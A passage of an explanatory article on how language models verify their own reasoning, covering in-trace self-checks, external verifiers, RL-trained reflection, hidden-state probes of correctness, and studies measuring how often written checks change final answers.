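# Self-verification inside language model reasoning and external checking of outputs

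## Where a check can sit

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. People use it to answer questions, solve mathematics problems, write software and carry out longer tasks. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so a person or a program has to check them.

A model can check its own work before it commits to an answer, or a separate step can check the answer afterward. Engineers build both kinds of check, often into the same system.

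### One token at a time

A model does not compose its answer whole. It writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in order from left to right. For each position it computes a probability for every token it knows, given the prompt and everything written so far, and one token is drawn from those probabilities. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

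p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Every factor after the first is conditioned on earlier output, because each token drawn becomes part of the input for all later tokens. Once a token is drawn in ordinary generation, "the model cannot revise it" (*Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, 2025).

A small example problem is to count the even divisors of 252, which factorises as 2² × 3² × 7. An even divisor must contain at least one 2, so the exponent of 2 can be 1 or 2. The exponent of 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and the exponent of 7 can be 0 or 1. Multiplying the number of choices for each exponent gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

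Now suppose the model sets all this up correctly but then writes "2 × 3 = 5". It next multiplies that 5 by the remaining 2 and answers 10. The second multiplication is correct, but the answer is wrong because the first product was wrong.

How much damage this does over a long output is disputed. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the pessimistic argument that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is fully correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and longer answers fare worse. The paper instead gives a small number of key tokens one error rate and all the others a much lower one, because grammar and context almost completely determine most tokens. It also points out that later tokens routinely revise earlier ones.

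*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), by contrast, treats past errors as making new ones more likely. If a step fails with probability q when everything before it is right, and c measures how strongly earlier errors interfere, step t fails with probability roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q at 1% and c at 0.1 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the tenth step fails about 2.4% of the time. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit c to data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, allow that an error passed from one step to the next may shrink or grow, depending on how the later step uses it.

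A model cannot delete an error it has already written, but it can correct the error in later tokens. After writing "2 × 3 = 5", for example, it can write "wait, 2 × 3 is 6", and the tokens after that depend on both the error and the correction. The claim in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself" is therefore true only in the sense that the original tokens remain.

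A model that answers immediately has no room to overrule its first attempt. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer and before committing to one, provides that room. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long trace first. The training template in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop paths that fail.

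### Generators and verifiers

The generator is the model that produces candidate answers, and the verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studies a set-up in which both are language models. The verifier receives the problem and the generator's solution, writes out its own reasoning and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Other verifiers return a score, and the engineer picks a threshold above which an answer passes.

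A verifier can accept a wrong answer (false acceptance), such as 10 for the divisor problem, or reject a correct one (false rejection). *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives an example of false rejection in which a rule that compares text strings treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. If a verifier returns a score, raising the threshold generally reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

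The rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the verifier accepts 72 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Its true acceptance rate is 72 out of 80, or 90%, so its false rejection rate is 10%. Its false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. But only about 6% of the 77 answers it accepts are wrong, because most of the generator's answers were right.

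Verifiers also differ in how much of a solution they check. V and colleagues separate outcome verification, which checks only the final answer, from process verification, which checks the reasoning step by step. A process verifier can identify "2 × 3 = 5" as the error, whereas an outcome verifier can at most report that the final answer, 10, is wrong.

### From the trace to a person

In an in-trace check, the model checks its own work inside the reasoning trace, before the answer is final. An external check comes after an answer exists. This distinction is based on timing, but some of the literature classifies checks differently. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) sorts feedback by source, so it classes a model's judgment of its own finished answer as "self-feedback", although the timing makes it an external check here. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their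 Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask separately when the correction happens and whether the same model makes it.

Inside the trace, the checker has access to everything, including the question, the factorisation and the line with the slip. It also has the generator's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model writes) because it is the generator. In the divisor problem, the model might check its count of even divisors by subtracting the odd divisors from the total. 252 has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 divisors, of which 3 × 2 = 6 are odd, leaving 12 even ones. That disagrees with 10, so the model goes back, finds the 5 and answers 12, and the user never sees the wrong number. The check doesn't need to produce a verdict, since the model can keep writing until the answer is right. Some models can also run code from inside the trace. The weakness is that the slip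 is still in the context, so a superficial check can copy it, again taking 2 × 3 as 5 and confirming the answer of 10.

A second pass calls the same model again to judge its finished answer. The engineer can continue the conversation with a request to check the answer or start a new one containing only the question and the answer. Continuing the conversation may not preserve the reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide, describes a conversation that keeps earlier questions and answers but discards the reasoning tokens, though it advises developers to pass reasoning back during a series of tool calls. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that lets developers keep or clear the thinking from earlier turns.

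In the example, the second pass can simply redo the multiplication if the finished answer includes the line "2 × 3 × 2 = 10". If the answer is only the number 10, the model has to solve the whole problem again and compare the results.

Depending on the request, a second pass can return only a verdict or repair the response. Kamoi and colleagues describe the usual repair procedure as three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response based on that feedback. Some systems skip the feedback and prompt directly for a better answer.

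Using another model as the checker changes the weights too. This checker receives only what the surrounding software sends it, which rarely includes the full trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model, and OpenAI also offers summaries instead of the raw text. Open-weight models are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, can pass the raw trace along. Given the question and the answer 10, a second model might write out its own count and reject the answer, or it might be a trained scorer that outputs a low number with no explanation. It can also rewrite the answer if the engineer asks for that.

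A program has no weights, and it can check only input it can parse. For the divisor problem, a few lines of code can try every whole number from 1 to 252, count those that are even and divide 252 exactly, and compare the count with the proposed answer. The count is 12, so the proposed answer of 10 is wrong. A proof checker such as Lean is stricter, accepting a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. It will reject every attempt to prove that 252 has ten even divisors, because no valid proof exists. Such a checker is a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts an answer that breaks the rules it checks.

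Checking programs mostly accept or reject an output, sometimes with an error message that locates the problem. The divisor counter is unusual because it computes the right answer as part of the check, so software could just substitute 12. Tests can show that code fails on some case, but they don't fix it. Cai and colleagues add that such tools give evidence only about what the formal specification covers. If the generator misread the question before anyone wrote the specification, the program may well accept a wrong answer.

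A person can check the answer last, using knowledge that isn't in the prompt, such as what the answer is for. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* says that automated tests show whether code works, but human review is still needed to see whether it fits the wider system. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists three forms of human feedback, which are yes-or-no judgments, labels that supply the correct answer, and preferences between two candidates. It notes that labels give more information than yes-or-no judgments but take more human effort. For example, if a model answers that 252 has 10 even divisors, a person could mark the answer wrong, or could list the divisors and correct it to 12.

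| Position | What the checker receives | Generator's weights? | Generator's context? | Repair or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the trace | Question and the whole trace so far | Yes | Yes | Repairs before the answer is final |
| Second pass by the same model | Question and finished answer, sometimes the trace | Yes | Partly, as the engineer chooses | Either |
| Another model | Question and answer, seldom the raw trace | No | Only what the software sends | Either |
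| Program or proof checker | A number, code or formal proof it can parse | None | No | Mostly verdict, sometimes with an error message |
| Person | Whatever the system displays, plus outside knowledge | None | Partly | Either |

### Plan, execute, verify

A single check at the end is not enough for longer tasks. The common pattern is to make a plan, carry out its steps, verify the result, and go back if something fails. For the divisor problem, a natural plan is to factorise 252, count the choices for each prime, and multiply the counts.

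A reasoning model can run this whole cycle inside its own trace, although the stages tend to blur. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe traces in which the model defines the problem, breaks it into parts and works through them to an interim answer, reconsiders that answer one or more times, and then settles on a final one. They found that the model "plans as it executes", without the separate planning stage that people often use. *ReTrace* (2025), a tool for displaying traces, likewise uses a single label for breaking a problem into steps and solving them. No external process triggers the model's checks or determines when it has checked enough.

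Outside software can impose the same cycle through separate calls. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines which call comes next, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. In one of the workflows it describes, one call generates a response and another evaluates it, in a loop. Another workflow puts programmatic gates between steps, so one call's output must pass a test before the next call begins. In both, the code runs the check every time, and the programmer chooses what happens when a check fails.

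Separate calls also limit the information each part receives. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the planner writes instructions for each subtask, and the executor receives those instructions and the outputs of earlier subtasks, but never the original task. For the divisor problem, an executor might get the numbers 2, 3 and 2 and an instruction to multiply them. If it returns 10, a verifier can reject that result and the software can request it again without redoing the factorisation. But because the executor doesn't have the original question, it can't tell whether those were the right numbers to multiply.

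The word "verifier" can also refer to a check on a plan. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) place the verifier between planning and execution, where a person, another model or a set of rules inspects the plan. They recommend giving an automated verifier a different prompt, persona or model from the planner, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. A separate refiner may then fix whatever the verifier flags. Checking this early is meant to stop a bad plan before it leads to costs or actions that nobody can undo. It would not catch the mistake in the divisor problem, which occurs after a sound plan has been made.

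*VReAct* (2026) checks both the plan and the final answer. Eleven rule-based gates examine the plan for faults such as duplicate subtasks, references to steps that do not exist yet, or tools the system does not have. One model judge then checks whether the steps would answer the question if each succeeded, and another checks whether the evidence gathered supports the final answer. Other guards cut off repeated actions and unreadable output. The paper classes these as loop control, not verification, because they keep the system running without testing whether anything is right. In the divisor problem, where the slip is in the multiplication, the plan gates and the plan judge should both pass the plan. The final judge is the first check that could catch the 10.

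The two kinds of cycle can also nest. When the executor in an outside workflow is a reasoning model, it may write "2 × 3 = 5", correct the mistake in its own trace and return 12. The verifier that the engineer placed after it then receives a correct answer and has nothing to repair.

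## How a model checks itself while it reasons

Models can learn to go back and correct mistakes such as "2 × 3 = 5" without a programmer writing a rule for it. They can learn this from training that scores only the final answer.

### Rewarding only the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times and an automatic rule marks each final answer right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, this way. The company started from a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward that ignored the content of the reasoning and had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the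 answer inside the right tags.

For each question the model produced 16 outputs, and the algorithm compared each output's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an output more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 of 16 attempts at the divisor problem end in 12 and that all 16 use the tags properly. Each correct attempt then gets an A of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If one correct attempt and three wrong ones contain a check, their values of A add up to zero, and training has no net effect on how often the model checks. If three correct attempts and three wrong ones contain a check, the sum is about 3.5, and checking becomes more common. Checking therefore becomes more common only where attempts that include it succeed more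 often than attempts that don't. When all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every A is zero and the rewards for that question don't change the model.

This method applies A to the whole output, so unlike methods that reward the check itself, it can't separate the lines that helped from those that didn't. A "let me double-check" that tests nothing neither gains nor loses on average.

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew much longer. DeepSeek-AI counted ten words that experts had picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one trace from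 partway through training, the model squared an equation twice, got a fourth-degree polynomial, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again from the original equation.

The word counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument, and because longer outputs contain more of every word. DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, which made both output length and accuracy jump, so some of the late surge in "wait" may be due to the higher limit.

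DeepSeek-R1 is a less pure case because DeepSeek-AI first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. DeepSeek-AI later trained smaller "distilled" models to imitate reasoning samples from DeepSeek-R1, and these models could have copied some of their checking habits directly from those samples.

### What the base model needs first

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that never appears in a successful attempt. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at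 about 30%.

The researchers looked for four behaviours in the outputs: verification, backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

To test whether this difference caused the gap, they trained Llama, before reinforcement learning, on a small set of Countdown traces that another model had written to display chosen behaviours. After training on traces with backtracking, Llama matched Qwen under reinforcement learning. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left its score at roughly 30–35%, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the improvement. Traces that displayed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked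 as well as correct ones. Apparently the base model needs only some tendency to check and backtrack, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the uses that lead to correct answers. When the starting traces contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

These findings come from small models and a single puzzle, Countdown. The researchers got a similar result with general mathematical text. They selected documents that already contained the behaviours, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. But they again tested the model on Countdown.

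They also saw Qwen's checks become harder to find. Earlier in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. So a model that writes fewer checks isn't necessarily checking less.

### One check, step by step

A written check begins with a trigger. Marjanović and colleagues observe that in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces this is often "wait" or "alternatively". The trigger is an ordinary token, but once it is in the context, the model is likely to re-examine its earlier work. These words don't always start a check. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a sentence as a check only if it refers to something the model has already stated and is meant to test it. "Let me think again" doesn't qualify, and neither does "Alternatively, consider…", which introduces a new approach.

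The next few words determine what the model tests. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes local checks, which test a recent step while the reasoning continues, from global checks, which test a complete answer. Local checks were about three times as common, at 19.1 per trace compared with 6.1. In the divisor problem, the model makes a local check if it redoes 2 × 3 right after writing 5, and a global check if it counts the odd divisors after reaching 10.

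The model might then test its answer by repeating a calculation, substituting the answer into the original conditions, or solving the problem another way. In one of DeepSeek-AI's sample traces, the problem reduces to finding a positive whole number n for which √(n⁴ + 289) is also whole. The model finds n = 12, substitutes it to get √21025 = 145, and accepts the answer. It then asks whether 12 is the only solution and concludes that it is because the question specifies a unique one. The substitution would have exposed a wrong n, but the uniqueness check could not have failed because it relied on the question's wording. In another sample, about a short program, the model works through the example in the prompt by writing down what each call should return. It has not run the code, so a mistaken belief about how the language works could go unnoticed.

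The verdict is usually a short phrase such as "that works" or "this is wrong". The model generates it from the context like any other phrase, so it may not agree with the test. After a pass, the model moves on to the next step or writes its answer. After a failure, it can repair the faulty step or go further back and try a different approach. *ReasoningFlow* found that when a local check explicitly corrected an earlier step, the corrected version was more likely than the original to be right and to feed into the final answer. Global checks, by contrast, mostly end by restating the answer already reached.

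### Inside a model that plays Countdown

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun et al., 2025) examines what happens inside a model just before it writes a verdict. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with the DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe. The training made the model's traces so uniform that every attempt ended in one of two labels. With a target of 28, for example, the model wrote either "(this works)" or "(not 28)". The researchers could therefore stop the computation right before "this" or "not" and examine it.

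For every token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. The model's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Its gated linear units add stored vectors to the hidden state, in amounts that depend on what the state already contains. Some of those vectors make particular words more likely.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input, to predict which label the model would output. The probe was usually more than 90% accurate in all but the first few layers. They also took two directions from the probe, one for success and one for failure. Adding one of these directions to the hidden state could make the model output the success label when it hadn't found a solution, or the failure label when it had.

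They then searched the gated linear units for the stored vectors closest to those directions. The success vectors lay near words such as "yes", "correctly" and "exactly". The failure vectors lay near words for "failed", "not enough" and "impossible", many of them Chinese. Most of the vectors with a readable meaning were in the second half of the network. Switching off the success vectors made the model less certain, but "this" remained its most likely next word, so these vectors could not be the whole mechanism.

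The rest of the mechanism was in the attention heads. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt whenever the trace had just reached a correct result. Nearly all of them came earlier in the network than most of the success vectors. The team ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success vectors, then switched them off one at a time. On 300 puzzles that the model had previously solved and labelled correctly, switching off three heads, all in layer 17, nearly always stopped it from recognising its solutions, so it labelled correct results as wrong and kept generating attempts. Most of the success vectors also became almost inactive. This is consistent with the heads retrieving the target, a match activating the success vectors, and those vectors making the word "this" more likely.

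Switching off other small sets of heads could also disable the check, so Lee and colleagues don't present the three heads as the full circuit. They repeated the experiment on the base model before reinforcement learning, using worked examples in the prompt to get output in the same format. Switching off the heads that attend to the target again disrupted checking almost every time, although switching off only the three-head subset had less effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning sharpened a mechanism the base model already had, which fits what Gandhi and colleagues found in the behaviour of base models.

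Self-verification was harder to disable in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. The smaller set of attention heads that worked for this still had 351 members. Even with those heads disabled, the model usually recovered. It first labelled a correct solution wrong, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. The model apparently has other ways to make the comparison.

Countdown is an easy case because the prompt contains the target number. The model only has to compare two numbers already in its context, a kind of lookup that attention heads are well suited to. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification, and contrast it with prior-based verification, which relies on general knowledge. They suspect that both use similar regions of the hidden state, but they have not located those regions for prior-based verification. The divisor problem gives the model 252 but not 12,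 so the model must first produce something to compare its answer with, and it can make a mistake in that step too.

Even in Countdown, comparing a result with the target doesn't check the arithmetic that produced it. In one of the study's sample traces, the model calculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6 and labels the attempt "(not 28)". The label is correct despite the error, but the same mistake in a combination that equals 28 would have made the model reject a solution.

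### Reading correctness before the answer

The Countdown probe predicted the verdict the model was about to write. Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct, regardless of what the model then writes about it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the reasoning traces of six models wherever words such as "wait" or "double-check" marked a new line of reasoning. Another model labelled the intermediate answer in each piece as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a probe to predict this label from the hidden state at the end of the piece. They evaluated the probes mainly by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

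Probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 0.84 on MATH (competition problems), 0.82 on GSM8K (school word problems) and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The best result, above 0.9, came from a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, but that test set had only 104 intermediate answers. A probe on a similar model without reasoning training did much worse, which suggests that training on long traces strengthens the signal.

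The model's hidden states carry some information about whether an intermediate answer will be correct before the model writes it. On MATH, a probe that read the hidden state a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning was 14 points less accurate than the peak of 79%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 77% of the intermediate answers in that data were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have come close to the peak. The AUROC, which this imbalance doesn't inflate, also rose as the probe read states closer to the answer.

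The models don't make full use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated at least 90% likely to be correct, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With the threshold at 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

Probes vary widely in how well they transfer to other problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests probes that read the hidden state before the model writes anything, and these did worse outside their training data than Zhang and colleagues' probes did.

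| Study and model | When the probe reads | Trained on | Score on the same dataset | Score on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | After each intermediate answer | MATH | 0.84 | GSM8K 0.83, AIME 0.76, logic 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | After each intermediate answer | Logic | 0.67 | GSM8K 0.77, MATH 0.74, AIME 0.81 |
| *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, gpt-oss-20b | Before any output | MATH | 0.85 | GSM8K 0.73, AIME 0.50 |
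| *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Before any output | MATH | 0.74 | GSM8K 0.52, AIME 0.64 |

A probe can also rank answers fairly well on a new dataset while giving misleading probabilities. The probabilities from Zhang and colleagues' MATH probe were off by an average of 3 percentage points on MATH and 28 on AIME. More encouragingly, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that a probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench, a much harder set, as one trained on OlympiadBench itself, and that transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse.

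One reason for the uneven transfer may be that probes partly measure how hard a question is. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe can score well on a set of mixed difficulty just by detecting the hard ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on looped models, which run their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to a prediction that already took difficulty into account. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty alone can't do.

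The text of a trace is also quite informative. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model wrote verification or backtracking sentences. On Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.81 on both, and the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance.

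The researchers also restarted wrong traces from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some traces, a single step, such as a sign error, left almost no chance of recovery. The 8-billion-parameter model's probe rated 81% of these traces as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that stayed recoverable throughout. It was therefore worst at flagging the traces where a well-timed check might have helped most. A probe with a different training design used the same hidden states and ranked the two groups in the opposite order, so the weakness comes at least partly from the first probe's training. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length.

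Most of these experiments used small models, but Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained a probe on MMLU questions to predict which multiple-choice option the model will finally pick, not whether that option is right. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe predicted the choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, well before a second model could do so from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose gradually, as did the second model's. Further training on 20 GPQA questions barely improved the probe.

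They then compared the probe's confidence with the points where DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those traces had 2 such points per 100 steps, and the others had 4.5. Their abstract says that these points occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support a claim that strong.

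Individual traces differ widely. DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, while the probe stayed above 90% for the same option. On a question about Python 3, the probe had reached 90% for an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model began to consider the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

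The order of events is less clear. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, written reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as in stretches without a shift, but this did not hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The pattern also changed with the number of steps examined, so these measurements can't establish whether a written reconsideration causes the model's choice to change or follows the change.

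## How often the written check changes the answer

Reasoning models often write an answer in the trace, check it, and then write it again. The text alone is enough to count how often the answer changes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters.

### From the first answer to the last

The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the AMC contests, OlympiadBench and MATH-500, and each model produced 3,427 traces. A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, read every trace line by line and listed the candidate answers, meaning any value that answers the question or needs only a trivial last step to do so. People reviewed 426 of these candidates and accepted 94%.

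Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if both candidates are right, or if both are the same wrong answer. It is corrective if the first is wrong and the second is right. In the divisor problem, a trace that reaches 10, recounts and gets 12, and then states 12 twice more has one corrective reflection and two confirmatory ones.

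More than 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens according to the paper's main text, but 15% to 41% according to the averages in its appendix. The models' final answers were between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than their first answers.

The share of corrective reflections is a poor measure of how well the checks work. DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answer was right about 89% of the time. Suppose it attempts 100 problems, gets 11 wrong at first, and writes five candidate answers for each problem, which makes 400 reflections. Even if it corrected all 11 wrong answers, under 3% of its reflections would be corrective. The share is lowered further because gpt-oss-120b is instructed to count every restatement as a new candidate. A line such as "so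 the answer is 12" adds a confirmatory reflection even if the model that wrote it has checked nothing.

It is more useful to ask how many of the wrong first answers the model repaired. The accuracies before and after reflection give a net figure, with right answers that the model spoiled subtracted from wrong ones that it fixed. Averaged over the five sets, this ranges from about 7% for the weakest models to 19% for Qwen3-8B. It also varies a great deal with the problems:

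| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, first → final accuracy | Wrong first answers repaired (net) | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final accuracy | Wrong first answers repaired (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% | 96.4% → 95.8% | None (slight loss) |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% |
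| MATH-500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |

Both models corrected about two-thirds of their wrong first answers on MATH-500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, but almost none on AIME. Some of the MATH-500 corrections may not be real. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly extracts an intermediate value as an answer, the trace looks like one in which the model corrected itself, and an extraction error rate of 6% is large compared with a gain of 5 points.

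The models also reflected more on easy problems. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidates per trace on MATH-500 but 3.7 on AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection is badly matched to difficulty. But if the repair rates are roughly right, the models reflect most on the problems where reflection is most likely to fix a mistake.

### Cutting the checks out

If late checks rarely change the answer, a model should lose little accuracy by skipping them. Kang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B by using a small detector to end the reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared. The model wrote 29.9% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a classifier that used only the question to determine whether to stop at the first candidate or allow a third. With this version, the model wrote 24.5% fewer tokens and scored 81.8%, 2.9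 points below the original.

That loss in accuracy means that wrong answers rose by nearly a fifth, from 15.3% to 18.2%. On MATH-500, stopping at the first candidate more than doubled them, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The detector probably caused some of these errors. On AIME 2024, stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although the first and final answers had differed in accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer. Zhang and colleagues avoided such a loss on MATH by stopping a different model only when their probe predicted from its hidden states that the answer was right.

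Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, targeted single checks, including checks of intermediate steps. They found that when a reflection merely affirmed earlier work, the model had usually given its first word a lower probability, with moving on as a likely alternative. So they blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. Across five models, this shortened outputs by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy. The models could still start a check with another word, or with a "wait" that had a high enough probability. The experiment therefore shows that models can do without the checks they were least likely to start, but not that they can do without checks altogether.

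### What training on longer traces improves

Traces with many confirmatory reflections still make good training material. Kang and colleagues took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model finish the response from there. The six resulting training sets, one for each cutting point, contained 28 million tokens each. Traces cut earlier were shorter, so the set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions, while the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

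They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest versions gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. First answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflections for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later reflections for 1.15.

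These models may not have learned to correct themselves because their training traces contained few corrections. Every trace cut at its first candidate had to end in the right answer, so the longer versions of the same traces would mostly show a model confirming an answer that was already right. But adding real corrections in a second experiment didn't help either. For 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one trace with a correction and one with only confirmations, and they varied the mix from all correction traces to all confirmation traces. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5% and 6% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend as the share of corrections rose.

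Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training and found that first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning strengthens verification and backtracking. Both findings can be true if much of the strengthened checking happens before the model writes its first full answer, because fixing an error there improves the first answer.

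### Changing the numbers in a step

To test whether a model used a particular check, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter a step and measure how the model's confidence in its answer changes. Counting answers can't show this. They record y*, the answer the model gives after its full trace. To test a step s, they cut the trace right after it, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability the model gives y*. They do this four times, once for each combination of the step intact or altered and the earlier steps intact or altered. They alter a step by adding a small random offset, between −3 and 3, to its numbers, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers.

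If C stands for the earlier steps, and s′ and C′ are the altered versions, the True-Thinking Score is:

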